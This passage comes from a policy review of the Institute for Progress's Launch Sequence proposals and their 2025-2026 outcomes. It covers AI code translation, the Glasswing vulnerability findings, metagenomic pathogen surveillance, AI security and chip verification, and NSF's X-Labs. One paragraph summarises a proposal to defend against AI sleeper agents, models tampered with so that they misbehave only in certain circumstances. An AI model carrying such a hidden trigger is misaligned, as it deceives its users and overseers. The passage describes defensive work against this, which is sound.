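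The largest successful translation so far had unusually good tests. In 2026 the developer of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used AI to translate its code from Zig to Rust. Translating some 500,000 lines took 11 days and cost about $165,000, according to *The Rustification of Bun*. Willison (2026) records that a test suite with a million checks, which did not depend on the programming language, helped the developer trust the result. Few volunteer projects have a comparable suite. *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*, daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum report on the proposal, puts the limit for reliable translation with human oversight at 5,000 lines.

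These cases also give a rough check on the budget. Translating 100 million lines would cost $2.3 million in AI use at Intel's price and $33 million at Bun's. Bradley and Sastry allow $5 million. The FRO could probably afford the translation, but it should expect to spend more on tests and start with small libraries. The number of lines translated is a poor target, since a translated library protects nobody until other software uses it. Adoption, which Bradley and Sastry would also track, is a better measure.

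### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

Translation leaves flaws in the libraries it doesn't reach, and it doesn't fix flaws unrelated to memory. In *Operation Patchlight* (2025), Miles Brundage proposes using AI to find and repair the remaining flaws before attackers exploit them. He argues that the market won't pay for this because, while an attacker can make millions from one ransom, the benefit of a repair is spread over many users, who can each wait for somebody else to do it.

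The first part of the plan, "Fix", is about open-source code. The government would persuade AI companies to give maintainers early and cheap access to each new generation of models, perhaps in return for faster approval of data centres. Non-profits would receive $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027. They would run AI searches for flaws, write patches, and pay people to check both.

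The second part, "Empower", is for the staff who run computers in places such as hospitals and power plants. American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. Brundage wants $1 billion in quick grants for AI assistants that would help staff install patches and suggest changes when a patch conflicts with other software. The two parts would together cost $2.4 billion over three years. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion a year of free or discounted AI for five years, which would cost them less than $1 billion a year because they sell AI use at a profit.

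The first payment looks too large for the time available. Fewer than five months of 2025 remained when the essay appeared, and its example of a good recipient, the open-source security initiative Alpha-Omega, had past funding in the low millions. However, Brundage says the plan would work at other sizes.

Anthropic has since tried something similar to the early access he wanted, though the similarity is not evidence that the essay influenced the company. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and gave selected companies and open-source groups access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search critical software for flaws.

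The model found flaws much faster than people fixed them. In November, the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings and counted 37,966, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers and were still waiting. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in September, so two months added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

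Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is unfair to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Roughly 5,100 flaws were fixed or waiting with a maintainer, and about 4% of those were fixed. KIberblick adds that the public record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. Some findings were wrong or unimportant. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

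VulnCheck also traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. That share, 0.45%, is very close to the one Bradley and Sastry assumed, although attackers had had only a few months to use the flaws.

Too few people are available to sort and fix reported vulnerabilities. From 17 September to 6 October 2026, the team that handles vulnerability reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused all its security work to rest. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the sorting and patching for JavaScript projects. Brundage anticipated this problem when he wrote that early access would not be enough without money for labour, and the 2026 figures suggest that labour should come first. More AI searches would mainly lengthen the queue of reports until somebody pays maintainers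 to work through it.

Companies have started to pay for some repairs. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, had fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project by October (Poireault, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, 2026). That is nearly twice the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's record, and it weakens the claim that nobody will pay without the government. But companies have the most reason to repair software their own customers use, so public money would do the most good in small libraries that customers don't ask about.

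### Detecting unknown pathogens

Most tests for infectious disease look for a specific pathogen. The common qPCR test uses probes that stick only to that pathogen's genome, so it can easily miss a new one. This matters more if AI helps people design viruses. Simon Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* (2025), cites a test of 322 difficult questions written by 57 virologists, on which leading AI models beat the great majority of experts.

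Grimm wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to use metagenomic sequencing, which means reading all the genetic material in a sample. The agency and its partners already collect suitable samples, and he asks for $80 million to sequence them from three sources:

- Nasal swabs from international travellers at 20 American airports ($44 million). Laboratories would have results within a day, and the system should notice a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers, or about one in 6,700.
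- Pooled wastewater from aircraft at six airports ($10 million). This would reveal a different set of pathogens before they had infected 0.04% of travellers. It takes up to two days, because wastewater contains less of each pathogen and needs more sequencing.
- Samples from patients with respiratory illness who tested negative for known pathogens ($26 million). These would show quickly if something new was making people ill.

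Testing swabs and wastewater is especially useful for detecting a virus that spreads before it causes symptoms, because the testing doesn't depend on anyone going to a doctor.

Recognising a pathogen nobody has seen before takes several steps. A machine breaks the DNA and RNA into short fragments and reads them, producing billions of readings a day at this scale. Software matches most of these to known organisms. A model trained on months of earlier samples then picks out a few hundred that look unusual for that source. Another model predicts the shape of the protein each fragment encodes, and an AI agent investigates further. In Grimm's example, one fragment matches no known virus, but its protein closely resembles the one influenza uses to enter cells, so the agent sends it to a human expert.

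Hardly any data exist yet for training such models, so Grimm stresses the need to publish the readings. He compares the plan to weather radar, which the government paid for and private forecasters then used. The CDC would remove human genetic material from the readings and release them within 24 hours. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, would pay companies and non-profits to develop the analysis. Grimm puts the total cost at up to $100 million a year but does not break down the spending beyond the $80 million.

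The sensitivity figures come from simulations, so a trial at one or two airports should test them first. False alarms are another worry. If the system flags hundreds of odd fragments every day and almost all are harmless, the agent must dismiss the harmless ones without missing a real threat. Grimm also doesn't discuss the risk that someone designing a virus could use the open data and tools to check whether it would stand out. Better detection seems worth that risk, but the risk is a reason to keep some of the detection methods private.

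By 2026, a network in Britain's National Health Service had developed and validated a way to use metagenomic sequencing in hospitals to identify the cause of severe lung infections within hours, according to *Pan-microbial pathogen detection in hours using metagenomic sequencing* by Oxford Nanopore, which makes the sequencing machines. Surveillance is harder because an airport system has to find traces of a pathogen among thousands of mostly healthy people, while a patient with a severe infection usually carries plenty of it. In *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, another proposal from 2025, Grimm wrote that no American government programme used metagenomic sequencing at scale. The hospital results make the laboratory part of his plan more credible, but detecting unknown pathogens in pooled samples still needs a large trial.

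### Securing AI and proving software correct

A state that stole a leading AI model would get its abilities without paying to develop it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo proposes a government programme to prepare for Security Level 5 (SL5), a standard of protection meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The programme would improve hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings, and government teams would regularly attack the systems to test them. Nevo wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 without having to do so immediately. The government would begin with small secure sites that can run AI models but not train them, and full-scale data centres would later cost tens of billions of dollars. A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology is working towards the same goal, and Thiergart (2025) described it in *Security* in May 2025, before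 the essay appeared. According to the institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and companies should be able to adopt the standard within three to six months of deciding to. A first version of the standard now exists, and it concentrates on work that takes years, such as construction and buying hardware, so that SL5 is possible by 2028 or 2029. The option is therefore more expensive than it sounds, because a company can't have a secure building ready in six months unless most of it has already been built.

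In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (2025), Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose adding a second processor to each AI chip so that owners can prove how they have used it. The processor would sit inside a case that wipes its secrets and disables the chip if someone tampers with it. It could confirm how much computing a training run used, or that a model had passed a safety test, without revealing the model. A three-year programme costing about $30 million would produce a prototype for industry to develop. The same processor could block training runs above a set size unless the developer had a licence, which is the kind of control that the collection's foreword calls brittle. New chips take years to design and install, and some researchers have since looked for methods that work sooner. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes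 devices that record traffic on a data centre's network, so that inspectors can check a random sample of the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also proposes collecting evidence of how a data centre uses its computers, but does not address undeclared computers. Adding processors to new chips would not solve that problem either, because a developcould train a model on older ones.

Evan Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (2025) is about models that someone has tampered with so that they misbehave only in certain circumstances. He proposes a $250 million pilot, run by a new AI Security Office, to test how vulnerable leading developers are and improve their defences.

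Patrick Shafto's *The Infinity Project* (2025) proposes a $112.5 million contest in which mathematics institutes would compete to translate all of mathematics into a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. Experts would translate some of it by hand, and AI trained on their work would do the rest within five years. The proposal belongs with the security essays because similar methods can prove that a program does what its designers intended. The link is indirect, because proving that the software in a hospital pump is safe also requires an exact description of what the pump should and should not do, which a complete library of mathematics does not contain. The case for paying people to make the first translations is much weaker than in 2025, because AI systems can now prove difficult theorems and write the proofs in Lean. Shafto had expected AI to struggle with long chains of reasoning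 until it had this training data. He has since become involved with expMath, a DARPA programme on AI and mathematics that his essay calls less ambitious than his own plan. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, thanks him for checking a description of the programme's work.

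## What governments and funders did with the proposals, 2025 to 2026

The Institute for Progress (IFP) gathered fourteen statements of support for the collection and published them below the science essays on its website. Only five mention the collection, and the rest are about AI and science in general. Eli Dourado of the Astera Institute, for instance, writes that AI is not certain to speed up scientific progress. The statements are good evidence that IFP has contacts across politics and the AI industry, but not that any of those contacts supports a particular proposal.

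Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation comes closest to endorsing specific projects, mentioning automated laboratories for new materials and methods for patching software. Erwin Gianchandani's praise for the collection's "refreshing sense of optimism" looks like the most important statement in hindsight, because he heads the National Science Foundation (NSF) directorate that later launched X-Labs.

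IFP also took the essays to Congress. In its January 2026 call for new proposals, IFP said it had submitted them to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) and was sending copies, bound as a book, to all 535 congressional offices. ASAP's deadline for submissions had passed six weeks before the first essays appeared, so IFP must have sent drafts or sent the essays late. Neither the submission nor the book is evidence that anyone in Congress acted on the essays.

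### X-Labs at the National Science Foundation

The largest public programme that IFP connects with the collection is Tech Labs, which began in December 2025 when NSF asked for comments on the plan. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) welcomed it. FAS's *Team Science needs Teamwork* compares Tech Labs to Focused Research Organizations (FROs) and predicts that the labs will be the first such bodies to run mostly on federal money.

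NSF renamed the programme X-Labs, the name Watney had used, before launching it in May 2026. It announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, and said it would pay them as they reached agreed milestones. It is using Other Transaction Authority, as Watney had recommended.

Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* reports that each team first gets $1.5 million for a nine-month trial, and that the teams NSF keeps then get $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years. In *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, Mervis reports a plan for perhaps half a dozen labs with as much as $300 million each over six years. Six labs at that maximum would cost $1.8 billion, more than the whole programme has, so some would have to receive less.

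Adam Russell runs X-Labs. He previously worked at DARPA and at its counterparts for intelligence and health. In an interview with Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, Russell says that teams should use the nine months to make some technical progress and to work out what their laboratory ought to look like. He defends the programme as a way of adding variety, because nobody knows which methods of funding science will matter most as AI advances. (Ruiz was one of the editors of The Launch Sequence.)

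NSF chose five topics for 2026. The first two were scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and components for linking quantum computers and other quantum systems. In September NSF invited proposals on AI for physical systems and announced two more topics for later in the year, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics".

NSF made its first selections on 7 December 2026. The Chicago Quantum Exchange reports that it picked seven sensing and imaging teams to negotiate terms for the trial phase. One is led by Qualla Labs, a University of Chicago spinout chosen over more than 300 other applicants. The company uses fluorescent proteins and dyes as quantum sensors inside living cells, and NSF intends to give it up to $1.5 million. No team had yet reached the stage when the large payments begin.

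NSF's programme is narrower than the one in Watney's essay:

| | Watney's proposal | NSF's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labs | 25 | Perhaps six |
| Funding per lab | $10–50 million a year | $10–50 million a year after the trial phase |
| Total funding | $250 million to $1.25 billion a year | About $150 million a year on average |
| Length of funding | Seven years, with renewal for up to 70% of labs | Up to six years |
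| Choice of subject | Some labs choose their own | NSF sets the topics |

The programme's $150 million a year is 60% of the smallest sum Watney proposed. The gap exists partly because he measured his total against the budgets of three agencies, and NSF is only one of them.

A more important difference is who chooses the subject. The trial phase of NSF's programme resembles one of Watney's four awards, the X04 planning grants, and the later phase resembles another, the X02 awards for removing a bottleneck. Nothing in it corresponds to the X01 awards for open-ended research. Under NSF's rules, a team applies within a topic the agency has picked and works towards technology that private investors can take over. These rules make failure easier to spot, but they leave out the most unusual part of the proposal, which was to let an institution set its own agenda.

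### Who deserves credit for the programme

IFP wrote in January that Watney's proposal had "inspired" the NSF programme. At the launch, NSF credited think tanks, metascience experts and study commissions without naming any. Circumstantial evidence supports IFP's claim. NSF dropped its own name for the programme in favour of Watney's, its range of funding per lab matches his, and Gianchandani had praised the collection four months before the agency asked for comments.

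Correa (2026), in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, credits "sharp policy thinking" by Watney with nudging the government towards X-Labs. As chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, Daniel Correa knows the history well, but he is not a neutral judge, because he gave IFP one of its fourteen statements and had championed FROs since 2020.

In Correa's account, IFP was one contributor among several. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques first proposed FROs to federal agencies, which were not ready to try them. Philanthropists then funded the idea, and Marblestone's organisation, Convergent Research, has launched ten FROs with hundreds of millions of dollars. Correa credits FROs with producing the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets and with cutting the cost of studying proteins by a factor of 27. Meanwhile, the CHIPS and Science Act gave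 NSF a new directorate with the legal freedom to fund research this way.

Watney deserves more credit than the collection does, because he had already made the proposal elsewhere. In *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, online by May 2025, he asked the White House to coordinate 20 X-Labs by 2026, each with the same $10 million to $50 million a year. The August essay adapted the idea to AI and raised the number to 25. NSF might well have launched its programme without The Launch Sequence.

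The people involved also overlap a good deal. Marblestone wrote one of the collection's essays, and Rodriques, Correa and Gianchandani each supplied a statement for it. They had been pressing for similar reforms for years, so it is difficult to separate the effect of one publication from that of the whole group.

### Objections to X-Labs

Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, criticised the idea in *Science*. According to a summary by Pacheco-Torgal (2026), Azoulay accepts that grants are bureaucratic and waste scientists' time, but argues that institutes with block funding would create their own hierarchies and concentrations of power. Grants also let scientists move between employers and apply to several funders, and they support the training of graduate students.

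This argument is stronger against permanent institutes than against the labs NSF is building. A lab that must reach milestones and closes after a few years has little time to become entrenched. The point about training is harder to answer. Watney counts reliance on students as a weakness of university laboratories, yet X-Labs will need to hire people trained elsewhere. Qualla Labs grew out of university research, including work at an institute that NSF funds.

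Other critics worry that X-Labs will take money from the rest of NSF. Mervis reported in June 2026 that the agency was cutting hundreds of basic science programmes by 20% to 30% or more, although its total budget had fallen only 3%. According to an internal memo, one unit would lose 30% of its budget of about $260 million. Unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, and the agency declined to comment. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, told Physics World that the Trump administration was trying to cut basic research as far as it could and put the money into an experimental programme.

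Correa calls this inaccurate. He says the money comes from the budget of Gianchandani's directorate and would not otherwise have gone to ordinary research grants. Van Deelen reported in the magazine *Eos* that the 2026 budget contained no funding for X-Labs, and that NSF officials expanded the programme and brought its launch forward. Both accounts can be true, but only if the directorate took the money from something else it could have funded.

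X-Labs is unlikely to explain most of the cuts. Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026) reported in August that NSF was holding back $1 billion for a White House project. X-Labs will cost about $150 million in an average year, so it could account for only a small part of that sum unless NSF was setting aside several years of funding at once. Congress had also tried to protect the research programmes. Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts* reports that Congress gave NSF about $8.75 billion for 2026 and barred it from cutting any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. That limit applies to whole directorates, so a 30% cut to one unit does not necessarily break it.

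The objection would become stronger if Congress cut NSF's budget. The administration has asked for only $4 billion for the agency in 2027, a cut of 54%, according to the physics organisation AIP. Congress refused a similar request for 2026. If it agreed this time, X-Labs would take nearly 4% of the agency's money instead of less than 2%, and far more researchers would compete for the rest. Watney's earlier paper proposed paying for the labs out of existing agency budgets, a modest request when he could assume those budgets would hold steady but a much larger one if they halve.

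Correa also raises a concern about accountability, because X-Labs have unusual independence at a time when the administration wants more political control over grants. Watney's design depends on a small group of expert reviewers with good taste. NSF had no permanent director when it launched X-Labs, and the administration had dismissed all 22 members of NSF's board a month earlier, so fewer people could object if the choices became political. Correa proposes publishing what each lab received and produced. In October NSF announced an Office of Metascience to study new methods of review and funding and to share the results. An obvious early project for the office would be to compare X-Labs with ordinary grants.

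### The other results IFP reported

In its January 2026 call, IFP listed several more signs that the proposals had gained "real-world traction". The evidence for them is IFP's own account as of that date.

IFP says Watney's proposal also inspired a bipartisan X-Labs bill. NSF created its programme on its own authority, so it can also drop it. A law could help X-Labs last longer and extend them to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has a far larger budget than NSF.

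A bill based on *The Replication Engine* was still in draft. The proposed pilot is cheap, so its cost matters less than whether the bill would also make grants depend on the AI agents' verdicts before the pilot ends.

A philanthropic fund to buy drug-approval filings from companies was announced on 22 January, the day before IFP published its call. A single donor could pay the $2.5 million that Teslo estimated. IFP's description doesn't mention bankruptcy, and if the fund also buys from healthy companies, it could collect more files on approved drugs than Teslo's plan would have, probably at a higher price.

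IFP and other philanthropic funders gave Herbie Bradley grants to explore founding a non-profit that would remove memory errors from open-source code and critical infrastructure. The grants are an early step towards the $100 million project proposed in *The Great Refactor*. Because IFP supplied some of the money, they are weaker evidence of outside interest than the fund is.

IFP also lists authors who are "continuing to build their solutions". Most of this work would have happened anyway. Nevo, Grimm and Payne were already working on their subjects when they wrote their essays. The list also includes Shafto, who works at DARPA, and Trask and Strahm, who are developing attribution-based control at the non-profit OpenMined. The collection may have brought these people attention or money, but IFP does not claim that it did. It is less clear whether Brodeur and Barbarioli would have done their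 work anyway. They are now building an AI replication engine at the Institute for Replication. The engine is close to what they proposed, but without the journals and federal agencies that were supposed to use it.

IFP's list covers nine of the sixteen proposals. The seven it omits include the peptide database, the self-driving laboratories and *Operation Patchlight*. Five months was too short for most of them to have led to a federal programme, and people may still have been working on proposals that aren't on the list.

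### The rolling programme

On 23 January 2026, IFP turned the collection into a permanent search for new projects. It said that large sums were becoming available and that philanthropists and officials kept asking how to spend them. It cited the OpenAI Foundation's commitment, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's ongoing shift of most of its giving to AI projects to fight disease, and the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to speed up science with AI.

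The original essays were addressed mainly to the federal government. IFP now also wants projects that can go ahead with philanthropic money alone, and it promises to spend much more effort on checking and refining them. The interest in philanthropy fits its experience, since philanthropists funded both the fund for drug filings and Bradley's grants within months. But donors can't easily replace the government in projects that need public authority as well as money, such as airport surveillance for new pathogens.

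Anyone can send in a pitch of 200 to 400 words, and there is no deadline. If IFP likes the pitch, it asks for an outline and then helps the author write a full plan of under 2,000 words, with advice from outside experts. It expects to publish the plan 8 to 14 weeks after accepting the pitch. IFP pays authors $10,000 on publication, and pays $1,000 to people who supply an idea that somebody else writes up or who refer a successful author. It then introduces authors to funders, policymakers and possible co-founders, and helps find someone to lead the project. IFP takes no ownership of the ideas or any resulting company.

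IFP particularly wants to hear from people who would carry out their own plans. That should reduce the number of good essays that nobody acts on, but it also means that more authors will stand to gain from the projects they recommend. The checking therefore matters, and IFP has appointed five advisers to help with it:

- Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy and used to work in the White House science office
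- Matt Clifford, who chairs Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)
- Kathleen Fisher, who runs ARIA and gave a statement for the original collection while at DARPA
- George Church, a Harvard geneticist who has co-founded dozens of biotechnology companies
- Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI

Zaremba's place on the panel could help projects get money from the OpenAI Foundation. It could also make IFP more reluctant to back a plan that OpenAI would dislike, such as a strict system for checking how AI companies use their chips.

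IFP has added a third theme, "adapting institutions", to science and security. It covers tools that would help governments use AI, help people tell real information from fake, and make agreements cheaper to negotiate. One suggestion is a digital credential that would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. The theme also covers how ordinary people can keep economic and political influence if AI does most of the work, though IFP admits it does not know which projects would be best in that area.

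IFP has also suggested more security projects, some of which fit awkwardly with the foreword's objections to central control. For example, it would like a non-profit to collect warning signs of bioterrorism from DNA manufacturers, equipment sellers and AI companies, including signs from people's conversations with chatbots. Most of these signs would be too weak to report to the police individually, but combining them might well catch a terrorist whom no single company would notice. It would also create files on many innocent people, so any plan for the non-profit would need strict rules on what it keeps and who can see it.

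The first new project, *The Deliverome Project*, appeared on 27 May 2026. It addresses what its subtitle calls the "delivery bottleneck in precision medicine". IFP had described the problem in January. AI could make it much faster to design gene therapies, but doctors still have no way to send a treatment specifically to most types of cell. IFP had asked for better tools to target particular tissues. The project is typical of the collection because these tools would help many developers at once.

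At the start of September, IFP had still added only one plan. It had been accepting pitches for more than seven months, over twice the longest time it had allowed for turning a pitch into a published plan. A slow start is understandable if IFP is rejecting weak ideas and checking the others thoroughly. But IFP issued the call because donors were already preparing to spend money, and one new plan gives them little to choose from.
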